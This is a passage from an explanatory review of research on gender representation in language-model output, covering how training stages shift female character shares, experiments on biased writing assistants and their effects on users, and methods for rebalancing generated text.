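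Both OLMo models used direct preference optimization, which raises the probability of accepted answers relative to rejected ones. What matters is therefore the difference between the two sets. Take only the pairs in which one answer has a woman and the other a man, and let p be the share in which the accepted answer is the one with the woman. If nothing else about the answers mattered, the ideal result of this training would be

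new odds of a woman = old odds × [p / (1 − p)]^(1/β)

Here β is a setting that controls how close the model must stay to its starting version. With p = 0.54 and β = 0.1, a common value, the odds rise almost fivefold. If 30% of the people a model wrote about were women, that share would rise to about 68%. The formula shows how a slight difference in the data could produce a large one in the output, although real training stops well short of this ideal and the quality of the answers matters far more than gender.

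OLMo 3's preference data could have a similar effect without anyone judging gender. In many of its pairs, the accepted answer comes from a large model, Qwen3 32B, and the rejected answer from a much smaller one, Qwen3 0.6B. If the large model writes about more women than the small one, the training would favour writing about women. The data are public, so researchers could count the female and male characters in both sets of answers, but neither Gadhia and colleagues nor Ettinger and colleagues report doing so.

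### Different prompts for different stages

The step from base model to assistant remains the most uncertain, because both OLMo studies changed the prompt at that point. Thaler and colleagues gave the base model openings such as "The carpenter works" and the later versions requests such as "Describe a specific person who is a carpenter". A request for a specific person encourages a name and a life story, while the opening may lead to a general statement about carpentry. The two prompts could produce different shares of women even from the same model.

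In the OLMo 3 experiment, the base model had to continue from the words "The carpenter is", while the later versions could begin their text in any way, for example, with a woman's name.

The later steps avoid this problem because the prompts stayed the same. In the older OLMo, women's share rose by a further 16.6 points between the SFT and Instruct versions, which is good evidence that preference training added women. In OLMo 3, the same step multiplied women's odds by only about 1.20. Supervised fine-tuning seems to have had the larger effect there, but the prompt also changed at that step.

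Researchers could separate the effect of post-training from that of the prompt by giving the post-trained versions the base model's prompt, since an assistant can also continue an unfinished text. Neither study reports this test. If women's share still rose by as much with the same prompt, the difference in prompts could not be the cause.

The role of the training text also needs a more direct test, in which researchers change the text and retrain the model. Yahia and colleagues came closest to this by comparing 25 small models whose developers had varied only the data. Leaving out Reddit brought the gender scores closer to neutral on both sets of sentence pairs. But the comparison used only one model per data mixture, and scores for some kinds of bias varied widely between models trained on the same data in a different random order. It also measured preferences between sentences, so it is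 unknown how removing Reddit would affect the number of female carpenters in a model's stories.

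## Effects on writers, readers and users

The training studies help explain why models write about so many women, but they can't show whether this changes anyone's views. For generated text to reinforce stereotypes, a model has to produce a skewed pattern, people have to read it or adopt it in their own writing, and their writing, beliefs or decisions have to change. No study appears to have followed all these steps from a generated story to a reader's later decisions. The evidence comes from experiments on separate steps, some of which used images instead of text.

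### Word suggestions on a phone

Baumler and Daumé (2026), in *When Stereotypes GTG*, tested whether people adopt the gender that a writing tool suggests. They analysed stories by 414 people, who each wrote seven on a phone. Up to three suggested next words appeared for 340 of them, as on an ordinary phone keyboard, and the other 74 saw none. The researchers used Llama 2 to generate the suggestions and instructed it to steer each story toward a particular kind of character. The same writer might see words that made a doctor a man in one story and a president a woman in the next.

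Three of the openings mentioned a doctor, a new president or a detective's partner without stating that person's gender. A fourth named one partner in a wedding, Joe or Sherry, without stating the other's gender. The remaining three stated a character's gender and tested traits, such as whether a teacher was likeable.

The table shows women's share of the characters whose gender the writer revealed, calculated from the published ratios of men to women.

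| Character | No suggestions | Suggestions of a man | Suggestions of a woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 14% | 12% | 45% |
| Detective's partner | 13% | 9% | 42% |
| President | 6% | 3% | 30% |

With suggestions of a woman, the odds of a female character were about five or six times as high as with no suggestions, but men were still the majority in all three roles. Suggestions of a man made no significant difference. That could mean people already write stereotyped stories without help, but the experiment had little room to detect a further shift toward men. For presidents, for example, the ratios work out to three women and 44 men without suggestions, and three women and 103 men with suggestions of a man.

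In the president stories, writers relied on suggestions about equally whichever gender the model favoured, but they accepted words that would make the president a woman less often than words that would make the president a man. The difference was 0.44 standard deviations for the president and 0.48 for the detective's partner. Suggestions of a same-sex wedding significantly increased the number of women marrying Sherry, but the increase in men marrying Joe could be due to chance.

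People's own stories also shared some patterns with generated ones. Without suggestions, writers more often made the detective's partner a man when the opening called the partner untrustworthy. Models similarly made most arrogant surgeons men.

Baumler and Daumé estimate that if a tool suggested women in half of the stories, 25.5% of the fictional detectives would be women. To match the 26.3% of US detectives who are women, it would have to suggest women in 52.2% of stories. These estimates assume that women's share rises in a straight line between the two conditions tested. They also assume that each writer sees suggestions of only one gender per story, whereas a real keyboard might offer "he" and "she" together.

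A tool's effect on the gender balance of a person's writing probably depends on how much of the writing they hand over. Unaided writers made 14% of their doctors women, while chat assistants asked for whole stories have often made most doctors women. Someone who copies an assistant's story gets the assistant's gender balance, while someone who accepts suggestions one word at a time keeps much of their own. Writers with elementary English overrode suggestions less often than any other group, so a tool's bias may affect their writing more.

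### Students with a biased assistant

In *Contaminated Collaboration*, students wrote a longer text with a chat assistant. The study recruited 123 undergraduates, 89 of them men, and had each write a career plan of at least 200 words for a fictional graduate. The students received biographies that differed only in the name and pronouns, which showed the graduate's gender. The experiment therefore tests how students describe a person whose gender they know, not whom they would invent.

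The researchers randomly assigned students to write without AI, with a neutral assistant or with a biased one. Both assistants used Llama 3.3 70B. In hidden instructions, the researchers told the neutral assistant to consider only the graduate's skills and experience, and the biased one to steer women and men toward gender-stereotyped jobs.

The table shows the share of sentences that a classifier labelled agentic (goal-directed). Cohen's d is the gap between men and women divided by the standard deviation. The last column gives the share of essays that recommended a job in which more than 60% of US workers are of the graduate's gender.

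| Condition | Students | Agentic, male graduate | Agentic, female graduate | Cohen's d | Stereotyped job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 40 | 75.0% | 63.2% | 0.66 | 45% |
| Neutral assistant | 41 | 67.6% | 64.4% | 0.22 | 39% |
| Biased assistant | 42 | 72.3% | 48.1% | 1.51 | 71% |

The biased assistant mainly changed essays about women. Among students writing about a woman, 70% of those with the biased assistant recommended a typically female job, compared with 15% of those with the neutral one. Among students writing about a man, the share recommending a typically male job was only slightly higher with the biased assistant, at 74% compared with 62%.

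The biased assistant's effects are clearer when it is compared with the neutral assistant than with no AI. Relative to unaided writing, it widened the gap in agentic language by about 12.5 percentage points, but the published figures imply a standard error of about 7 points. Considered separately, the drop in agentic language about women was significant (p = 0.037), as was the rise in stereotyped jobs (p = 0.024).

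*Contaminated Collaboration* also suggests, on weak evidence, that a neutral assistant may reduce stereotyping compared with unaided writing. The difference between 39% and 45% could easily be chance, and the agentic gap narrowed mostly because essays about men became less agentic.

None of the 42 students with the biased assistant reported noticing anything unusual. But each student saw only one biography, so they could not compare the advice for a woman with the advice for a man. The essays show that students used biased advice. *Contaminated Collaboration* suggests that students may also unknowingly internalise stereotypes, but the experiment did not test whether their beliefs about women and work changed.

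Its results also give little indication of how large the effect would be in ordinary use, because one assistant was told to stereotype and the other was told not to. The effect of an assistant with no instructions about gender could be anywhere between theirs. *Contaminated Collaboration* cites an earlier German-language experiment by Wambsganss and colleagues that found no measurable bias in either the assistant or the students' writing.

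### When ChatGPT knows the user's name

Both writing experiments deliberately changed what the model suggested. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence from ordinary requests, using 1.1 million messages that people had sent to OpenAI's ChatGPT. The researchers, who worked at the company, generated new replies to each message as if the user had a typically female or typically male name. The name indicated the user's gender, not a story character's. Some users may have specified a character's gender in their request, but the request was the same for both names.

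A second model, GPT-4o, compared the replies in pairs and judged whether giving one to a woman and the other to a man would reflect a harmful stereotype. Some pairs fit a stereotype by chance, so Eloundou and colleagues subtracted the rate of pairs that fit it in reverse:

net rate = share of stereotyped pairs − share of reversed pairs

If a model picked each story at random, with equal chances of a nurse or an engineer, a quarter of the pairs would give the woman the nurse story and the man the engineer story, and another quarter would do the opposite, so the net rate would be zero.

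The net rate was below 0.1% for random requests in all six models tested. It was highest for open-ended tasks such as writing a story. It exceeded 2% for stories by GPT-3.5 Turbo but stayed below 1% on every task for the newer models. In a check on 50 pairs, the model's gender ratings correlated strongly with people's (0.86).

The stories may have contained stereotypes despite these low rates. A model that wrote about a male carpenter and a female nurse for every user would score zero, because the user's name would make no difference. The measure detects unequal treatment of users, whereas most story experiments measure the stereotypes that all users receive.

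One result does concern the characters. When GPT-4o mini wrote stories, the judge chose the reply to the female name as the one using female pronouns for the main character in 52.7% of pairs, with ties counted as half. This is not the share of stories about women. If F and M are the shares of stories with a female main character for female and male names, the score is

score = ½ + ½(F − M)

A score of 0.527 means that the share of stories about women was about 5.4 percentage points higher for users with female names than for users with male names. Eloundou and colleagues treat these comparisons of story features as a proof of concept, because the judge often flagged differences that people did not see.

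If the difference is real, women would read slightly more stories about women, and men slightly more about men. The study did not measure how readers responded, and Eloundou and colleagues say they cannot determine real-world effects. At the time, ChatGPT had access to the user's name in only about 15% of chats.

Eloundou and colleagues also found that, on a selection of tasks, name-based stereotypes were roughly 3 to 12 times as large before reinforcement learning as after it. This is compatible with the rise in female characters during OLMo's training, because a model can write about more women for all users while its output depends less on the user's name.

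### Younger women in generated résumés

Employers use résumés to choose whom to hire, so a résumé can affect a decision more directly than a story can. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) had GPT-4o mini write nearly 40,000 résumés for 54 occupations, using three kinds of prompt. The first did not specify the applicant's gender, the second told the model to choose a gender and include it in the résumé, and the third supplied one of 32 names. Half the names were female and half male, and they were chosen to be similar in popularity, ethnicity and perceived age.

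Résumés generated for female names described applicants who were on average 1.6 years younger, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.9 fewer years of relevant experience than those generated for male names. The pattern was similar when the model chose the gender, with men 1.3 years older than women in the same occupation. Guilbeault and colleagues found no systematic age difference between women and men in the US workforce, so the résumés do not simply reproduce a real age gap.

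The same model then scored every résumé from 1 to 100. Older applicants received higher scores, and each additional year of age raised men's scores by 0.04 points more than women's. Over 20 years, that adds up to an extra 0.8 points for men, a small difference that could still change the order of applicants with nearly equal scores. Young women, however, scored higher than young men.

The experiment shows that a gender difference in generated text can carry over into an automated evaluation. No employers took part and the applicants were fictional, so the result is not evidence that an employer would hire fewer women.

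### What people believe after seeing images

The most direct evidence on beliefs comes from image search. In *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022) showed 130 Americans sets of images for four jobs that few people know, such as "peruker" (a wigmaker). The job titles did not indicate a gender. Men made up 90% of the people pictured for some jobs and 50% for others.

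Before seeing the images, participants more often expected a man in these jobs. After seeing a balanced set, they chose a woman as the more likely worker 58% of the time, compared with 31% after a mostly male set. They were also more likely to pick the woman over a male applicant after seeing the balanced set. Skewed depictions can therefore change beliefs and hypothetical hiring decisions, at least immediately afterwards.

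Guilbeault and colleagues tested more familiar occupations with 459 people, some of whom searched Google for images of each job and uploaded one. Those who uploaded an image of a woman estimated the average age of workers in that job as 5.5 years lower than those who uploaded an image of a man. But participants chose their own images, so someone who already pictured a young woman in the job may have picked a matching photo. A better estimate comes from a comparison with participants who searched for unrelated things, such as apples. These participants also associated younger ages with jobs they considered female, and searching for the occupations widened this age gap by 0.84 years.

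Several features of these experiments may not carry over to text. A page of images shows many workers at once, so the gender balance is easy to see. A reader usually meets one fictional surgeon at a time and would have to remember many stories to notice a pattern. *Online images amplify gender bias* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024) also cites research showing that people process images more quickly and remember them better than text. Search results seem to show real workers, whereas readers know that a story's surgeon is invented and may not treat her as evidence about surgeons.

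Readers' prior knowledge also matters. Vlasceanu and Amodio chose obscure jobs so that participants would have few beliefs about them, but almost everyone has an idea of who becomes a nurse or a surgeon. *Representativeness and face-ism* cites a 2015 study by Kay in which image search results shifted people's estimates of the gender balance in occupations by only about 7%.

### Whether more female characters weaken stereotypes

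If skewed depictions can strengthen a stereotype, depictions that contradict it might weaken it. Many recent models write mostly about women even in some male-dominated jobs, so their stories could lead readers to expect more female surgeons. Vlasceanu and Amodio found this effect with images. In a further experiment with 137 people, sets of images that were 70% women made participants more likely to expect a woman in the job, and sets that were 90% men made them less likely to. In another experiment, with 128 people, participants who saw mostly female sets also chose female applicants more often.

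No study appears to have varied the share of female surgeons in generated stories and then measured readers' beliefs. Baumler and Daumé surveyed their writers' beliefs about gender, but used the answers to examine which writers accepted which suggestions, not whether the suggestions changed those beliefs.

The closest test with generated text is *From Perceived Effectiveness to Measured Impact* (2025), which showed more than 1,200 people short statements in the style of social media posts and measured their implicit and explicit gender bias. The statements included stereotypes about women and replies to them written by ChatGPT. A story that simply includes a female surgeon is very different from a reply that argues openly against a stereotype, and it may influence readers without their noticing or have no effect at all.

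Even if stories influence beliefs as images do, the effect may depend on how they describe women as well as how many they include. An experiment could separate these effects by independently varying the number of female engineers in the stories and the way the stories describe them. It could then test readers' beliefs about how many engineers are women and what those women are like, both immediately and some weeks later.

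## Experiments in reducing the pattern

Researchers have tried to change who appears in generated text by intervening at every stage, from the training data to the wording of the request. They developed the best-known methods on GPT-2 or smaller models, so those results are now mainly of historical interest. Similar ideas have had mixed success in tests on newer models since 2025. The target in most experiments is an equal split between women and men, although some use the proportions in labour statistics.

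### Swapping gender in the training text

If the training text mostly refers to doctors as "he", the most direct remedy is to change the text. Counterfactual data augmentation adds a copy of each sentence with the gendered words swapped, so a training set that contains "The doctor ran because he was late" also gets "The doctor ran because she was late". If a job occurs with "he" in 80 sentences and with "she" in 20, the enlarged set has 100 of each, so the method gives every job an equal split.

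Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, tested the method on several small models, including a language model trained on 36,718 sentences. They compared the probability of each job after "He is a" with its probability after "She is a". Swapping every gendered word reduced the average difference by 85%. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts new text, rose by less than 1%. Because this test gives the model a gender and measures the probability of each job, it does not show how often the model would make a doctor a woman.

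Swapping every gendered word also produces nonsense, such as "King Elizabeth". Lu and colleagues therefore tested a version that leaves a gendered word alone when it refers to a named person and uses grammar to decide whether "her" should become "him" or "his". This version reduced the difference by only 46%, perhaps because it left more sentences unchanged.

The exception for names preserves facts, but it also leaves much of the training text about real people unchanged, so a collection of biographies in which most scientists are men would stay that way. The exception also doesn't cover facts stated without a name. For example, "She was the first woman to lead the department" would become "He was the first man to lead the department", which is probably false.

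The list of word pairs can also cause problems. Lu and colleagues' list pairs "manager" with "manageress", so "The manager said he was late" becomes "The manageress said she was late". The copy links "she" to a word that hardly anyone uses, and "manager" remains as strongly associated with men as it was in the original text.

Applying the method to the first phase of a current model's training would require processing trillions of tokens and retraining the model from scratch. Fine-tuning an existing model on a smaller, balanced set of examples takes much less computation.

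### Training toward a set share of women

Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, set a target for the model's output instead of changing the training text. They started with a version of GPT-2 that had learned to write Wikipedia-style biographies, of which only 7.4% were about women, and aimed to raise that share to 50%.

Let a(x) be the original model's probability of writing the text x, and let φ(x) be 1 if the text is about a woman and 0 otherwise. The method looks for the distribution p that solves

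minimise KL(p, a) = Σ p(x) log [p(x) / a(x)], subject to Σ p(x) φ(x) = 0.5

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far p has moved from the original model. Without it, a model could meet the target by writing the same two biographies over and over, one of a woman and one of a man. The solution has a simple form:

p(x) ∝ a(x) × e^(λφ(x))

Every biography of a woman becomes e^λ times as likely as before, relative to every biography of a man. If 7.4% of biographies are of women, the odds are about 0.08, so reaching 50% requires e^λ to be about 12.5.

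This formula defines the ideal distribution but isn't a practical way to write text one word at a time, so Khalifa and colleagues trained GPT-2 to approximate that distribution. They sampled texts, weighted each by how much more likely it was under the ideal distribution, and adjusted the model toward the texts with the largest weights. The share of women rose to about 36% (the paper gives both 35.6% and 36.7%), roughly two thirds of the way to the target.

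Even meeting the target exactly would have kept the stereotyped order of occupations, because a single target for all biographies raises the odds of a woman by the same factor in every job. Women would have made up half of the biographies overall, but most footballers could still have been men.

Khalifa and colleagues also combined the target for women with a requirement that every biography be about one field. For science, 74.7% of the texts met the requirement and 28.8% were about women. These totals do not show how many of the scientists were women. The share could be from about 5%, if nearly all the off-topic texts were about women, to 39%, if none were.

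### A target for each occupation

Giving each occupation its own target solves the problem of order. Smith, Diamant and Trippe (2025), in *Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints*, did this for Gemma 2 9B, a post-trained model from Google. They asked it for simple children's stories with openings such as "Once upon a time there was a lawyer named". In the stories, 18% of the lawyers were women, compared with 41% of lawyers in the US.

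In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen and colleagues asked the same model for stories, and it wrote mostly about women. The prompt probably explains the difference, since simple stories for small children also favoured men in other experiments. A correction that raises the share of women in one kind of story could therefore leave them overrepresented in another.

Smith and colleagues scored each story as 1 for a woman, −1 for a man and 0 if the gender was unclear. In the more effective of their two methods, training minimises

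(average score)² + w × KL(new model, original model)

summed over eight professions, where w sets how strongly the model must stay close to its original version. Each training step used 64 stories per profession, because a single story has no gender balance to measure.

This method left less than a third as much imbalance as the approach of Khalifa and colleagues, but it moved the model further from the original. Smith and colleagues found no drop in story quality in the examples they published. The gains did not carry over reliably to professions left out of the training. Of six such professions, four became more balanced and two became less balanced.

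The detector may also make the result look better than it is. It checks for a pronoun at the start of the second sentence, then for a title or first name in the first, and the published imbalance excludes stories it cannot classify. If training made male characters harder to classify, the remaining stories would look more balanced than the full set. Two of the four published stories from a fine-tuned model are about someone called Sam, who is first referred to as "he" after the second sentence. Four stories are too few to show whether this affected the figures.

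### Success with short answers but not with stories

In *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning*, Jiang, Keleg and colleagues (2026) compared several methods on small Qwen and Llama models. Their own method assigns each gender a "steering token" that comes before the model's answer. Training makes the probabilities of these tokens match the target and teaches the model to write an answer that fits the token. To generate a text, the software draws a token at random according to those probabilities, and the model continues from it.

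The table shows how far women's share was from 50% on average, in percentage points, for US occupations when the target was an equal split. In the short-answer task, the prompt asked directly for the worker's gender, while in the other task it asked for a story about a day in the life of someone in the job.

| Method | Qwen2.5 7B, short answers | Llama 3.1 8B, short answers | Qwen2.5 7B, stories | Llama 3.1 8B, stories |
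|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 30.6 | 35.6 | 38 | 38 |
| Target stated in the prompt | 40.9 | 23.7 | 35 | 35 |
| Fine-tuning on balanced examples | 5.1 | 4.9 | 37 | 37 |
| Preference training | 50.0 | 50.0 | 36 | 35 |
| Steering tokens | 6.1 | 9.1 | 38 | 37 |

With 100 answers per occupation, chance alone would produce an average distance of about 4 points, so fine-tuning on balanced examples almost reached the target for short answers. Steering tokens did slightly worse for these two models, but they came closer than fine-tuning when the target was the gender balance of the US workforce. The average distance from that target was 8.6 points for Qwen and 10.8 for Llama with steering tokens, compared with 24.7 and 14.7 with fine-tuning.

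Preference training was the worst method for short answers. A distance of 50 points from an even split is the largest possible and means that every occupation had become entirely female or entirely male. Jiang and colleagues argue that this kind of training pushes a model toward a single best answer. It was also a poor fit for the 50% target, because preference pairs that favour the woman half the time and the man half the time give no net push, so even ideal preference training would leave the starting gender split unchanged.

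None of the methods had much effect on gender in stories. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a model's existing associations become harder to override as the text gets longer. Another possible reason is that only a few words in a story determine the character's gender, so training on whole stories mostly teaches the model other things. Smith and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring only the gender, and their prompt made the model name the character immediately. Their result shows that training can balance gender in at least some stories, but a method's success with short answers is little evidence that it will work on stories.

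Side effects were small in both studies. The two Qwen models that Jiang and colleagues trained with steering tokens scored within about two and a half points of the originals on tests of general knowledge, mathematics, truthfulness and instruction following. But all these methods require access to the model's weights, so ordinary users of closed models cannot apply them.

Developers can use the same kind of training to aim for an unequal split. *LLM Bias Detection and Mitigation through the Lens of Desired Distributions* (2025) defines bias as a departure from whatever distribution the developer wants, including one that matches a mostly male workforce. When the goal is equality, it counts any share between 45% and 55% as equal.

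### Intervening while the model writes

Self-conditioning changes a model's internal activity during generation without changing its weights. In *Self-conditioning Pre-Trained Language Models*, Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2022) collected sentences that contained a concept, such as "woman", and sentences that did not. They ranked the model's units, the small components whose outputs make up its internal activity, by how well each one distinguished the two sets. While the model wrote, they fixed the top-ranked units at their average values from the sentences with the concept. They increased the number of fixed units until "she" and "he" were equally likely.

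The experiment used the medium version of GPT-2 and 1,037 sentence openings, such as "The nurse said that". Reaching gender balance took a median of about 15 activated units for "woman" and about 4 for "man", less than 0.01% of the units analysed. The more strongly an occupation initially favoured men, the more "woman" units it needed (a correlation of −0.81), so no single number of units would balance every occupation. Warriors, priests and footballers were among those that needed more than 20.

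Suau and colleagues compared the method with two others. FUDGE uses a second model to predict whether a text will go on to include a given topic, and adjusts next-word probabilities accordingly. PPLM repeatedly changes the main model's internal state to make the words on a chosen list more likely. The table gives the text's median perplexity, measured by another language model, once "she" and "he" were equally likely. Lower perplexity means more natural text.

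| Method | Activating "woman" | Activating "man" |
|---|---|---|
| Self-conditioning | 69.5 | 64.6 |
| FUDGE | 85.4 | 83.3 |
| PPLM | 288.2 | 262.5 |

The comparison favours self-conditioning, which drew on about 1,500 example sentences per concept, while the other two methods had only the word "woman" or "man". Suau and colleagues accept that a longer list might have helped those methods. With so little input, FUDGE tended to repeat the word. The PPLM text was so unnatural that its equal shares have little practical value.

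Self-conditioning also seems to have changed more than the pronoun. With 30 "woman" units active, GPT-2 continued "The warrior desired that" with a woman who wants to be with her lover, another who hopes to bear children, and a third who had "the courage and strength". These are a few selected examples, but they suggest that activating units that respond to a whole concept may bring in other things the model associates with women.

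Counterfactually aware generation (CAFIE), a method from 2023, also works while the model writes. It compares the probabilities of the next word after the actual text with those after a version that mentions a different group, and uses the comparison to make the output more even across groups. For example, it would compare the probabilities after "The woman worked as" with those after "The man worked as", which can give women and men more similar jobs. But the method needs a word that refers to a group, so that it can swap in another, and a request for a story about a surgeon contains no such word.

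### Asking for balance

People who use a model through a website can usually change only the prompt. *Causally Testing Gender Bias in LLMs* (Chen, C R and colleagues, 2025) discusses prompting as a remedy and provides a benchmark that could test it. The benchmark puts each of 40 jobs into the same 50 templates, so that differences between jobs cannot come from the wording. Half the templates ask for the worker's gender, and half are indirect, such as a request that the model talk about the last time it met someone in that job.

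With the indirect templates, ten open models gave men an average of 73% to 94% of the probability in the 20 male-dominated jobs, depending on the model, and women 55% to 87% in the 20 female-dominated jobs. An instruction to include more women could bring the male-dominated jobs closer to balance, but it would push the female-dominated jobs further from it. A request for balance therefore has to raise the share of whichever gender is underrepresented in each job.

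Asking models for gender balance in the prompt has given weak or inconsistent results. Smith and colleagues asked Gemma 2 to use male and female characters "with roughly EQUAL PROBABILITIES", which reduced the imbalance but left much of it. In the short-answer test by Jiang and colleagues, stating the target in the prompt moved Llama 3.1 8B closer to an equal split and Qwen2.5 7B further from it.

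Asking the models for realism gave worse results. When Jiang and colleagues told the models to follow real-world statistics in stories about US workers, the average distance from those statistics rose from 26 to 43 points for Qwen2.5 7B and from 23 to 45 points for Llama 3.1 8B.

A request for equal shares is hard to satisfy partly because it describes a set of texts, while each session produces only one. The model cannot check the gender of the characters in its other sessions, so it has to give "she" and "he" almost equal probabilities within each story.

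Dimgba, Oba and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations*, avoided this difficulty by asking for 24 stories at once. They used three requests for each of 25 occupational groups. In the first, they asked only that every character have a gender and an ethnicity. In the second, they also asked for "an equal and balanced proportion" of both. For the third, they showed the model the distribution of genders and ethnicities in its first set of stories, asked it to explain that distribution, and added the explanation to the request for balance.

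The table shows how many of the 25 groups had exactly 12 women and 12 men.

| Model | Plain request | Request for balance | Balance plus explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 16 | 21 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8 | 21 | 17 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 10 | 11 | 8 |

The explanation seems to have helped Claude, but a simple request worked better for the other two models. Each figure comes from one set of stories per group, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. Women outnumbered men in all 17 groups that GPT-4 Turbo left unbalanced after the explanation.

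Even the plain request produced exact splits far more often than independent stories would. If a model chose each character's gender by a fair coin toss, it would produce exactly 12 women and 12 men 16% of the time, or in about four of the 25 groups. The models probably balanced each list as they wrote it, since the earlier characters helped determine the later ones.

That advantage disappears when a user asks for only one story, as a parent might at bedtime. Asking for 24 also shortened the stories to between one and three sentences, while a request for one story often produced more than 800 words. The method could still suit a publisher who needs many short examples.

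### Lists of real scientists

Balance is harder to achieve in a list of real people, because the model has to name women who exist and fit the request. Espín-Noboa and Méndez repeated the physicist recommendation tasks with 22 models, varying the temperature, the instructions about whom to include, and access to web search, all of which a user or application can control. They collected most of the answers between December 2025 and January 2026.

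Raising the temperature made the names vary more from run to run but hardly changed the gender balance. It also made more of the replies unusable. A higher temperature makes unlikely names more common, but those names may belong to less famous men as easily as to women.

The researchers tested the instructions on requests for 100 leading physicists. Asking for a gender-balanced list increased gender diversity, but fewer of the names matched a real author in the American Physical Society (APS) records. Parity with the field changed little. Diversity and parity both depend on the share of women, but diversity can increase without parity changing. For example, if women are 15% of a field, a list that goes from 5% to 25% women becomes more diverse but stays 10 points from the field's share. The instruction may also have had little effect in many of the models.

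Requests for women only had the lowest accuracy and the lowest parity. The low parity follows from the request, since a list with no men cannot match a mostly male field, but the low accuracy is a real problem. The APS records include far more than 100 women, so a shortage of women in the field does not explain the low accuracy. The result fits the earlier finding that models recognise female physicists less often than men with similar records. If a model can produce few real names that fit, a request for 100 may lead it to invent the rest.

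Web search had nearly the opposite effect. When Espín-Noboa and Méndez tested it on two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5, accuracy stayed high and sometimes rose slightly, but gender diversity fell. Search may favour people who already have many pages about them, which would bring back the bias towards famous people.

No intervention improved both accuracy and parity. A user who wants more women on a list can ask for them, but then needs to check every name. An application could instead choose from a database of verified names, so that a request for balance would not lead the model to invent physicists.

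### One text and many texts

Someone who reviews stories one at a time may find nothing to correct, because a story about a male surgeon is not wrong in itself and the pattern appears only across many stories. If the reviewer responds by rewarding every story about a woman, and nothing else limits the training, the model will learn to write only about women.

A reward for individual texts can still produce a balanced total if its size depends on the starting share of women. Raising the share of women among lawyers in Gemma 2's children's stories from 18% to 50% means multiplying the odds that a lawyer is a woman by about 4.6. For a model whose nurses are 98% women, the odds that a nurse is a woman would have to be divided by 49. Each occupation needs its own correction, and a change in the prompt or the model can make that correction wrong.

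An application could also draw "woman" or "man" at random and add the word to the prompt, which would give the intended shares as long as the model followed the instruction. But stating the gender can change the text in other ways. In OLMo 3, post-training increased the variety of stories about women much less when the prompt stated the gender than when the prompt left it unspecified.

Equal counts also leave open how the texts describe women and men. In the ideal solution of Khalifa and colleagues, every text about a woman gains probability by the same factor. The probabilities of those texts relative to each other therefore stay exactly the same:

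p(x | woman) = a(x | woman)

The method changes how often women appear while preserving everything the model associates with them.

A request can change how a model describes characters as well as how many of each group it includes. Dimgba and colleagues found that their explanation method shifted the words in the stories from support and collaboration toward leadership and innovation. But their published word lists compare characters by ethnicity, so they do not show whether the descriptions of women and men became more alike.

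Khalifa and colleagues' approach could cover descriptions of people, because it accepts a target for any feature that software can detect. For example, a developer could require the model to describe equal shares of female and male engineers as advocates for diversity. But each target covers only one difference, and the developer would have to decide in advance which differences to remove.
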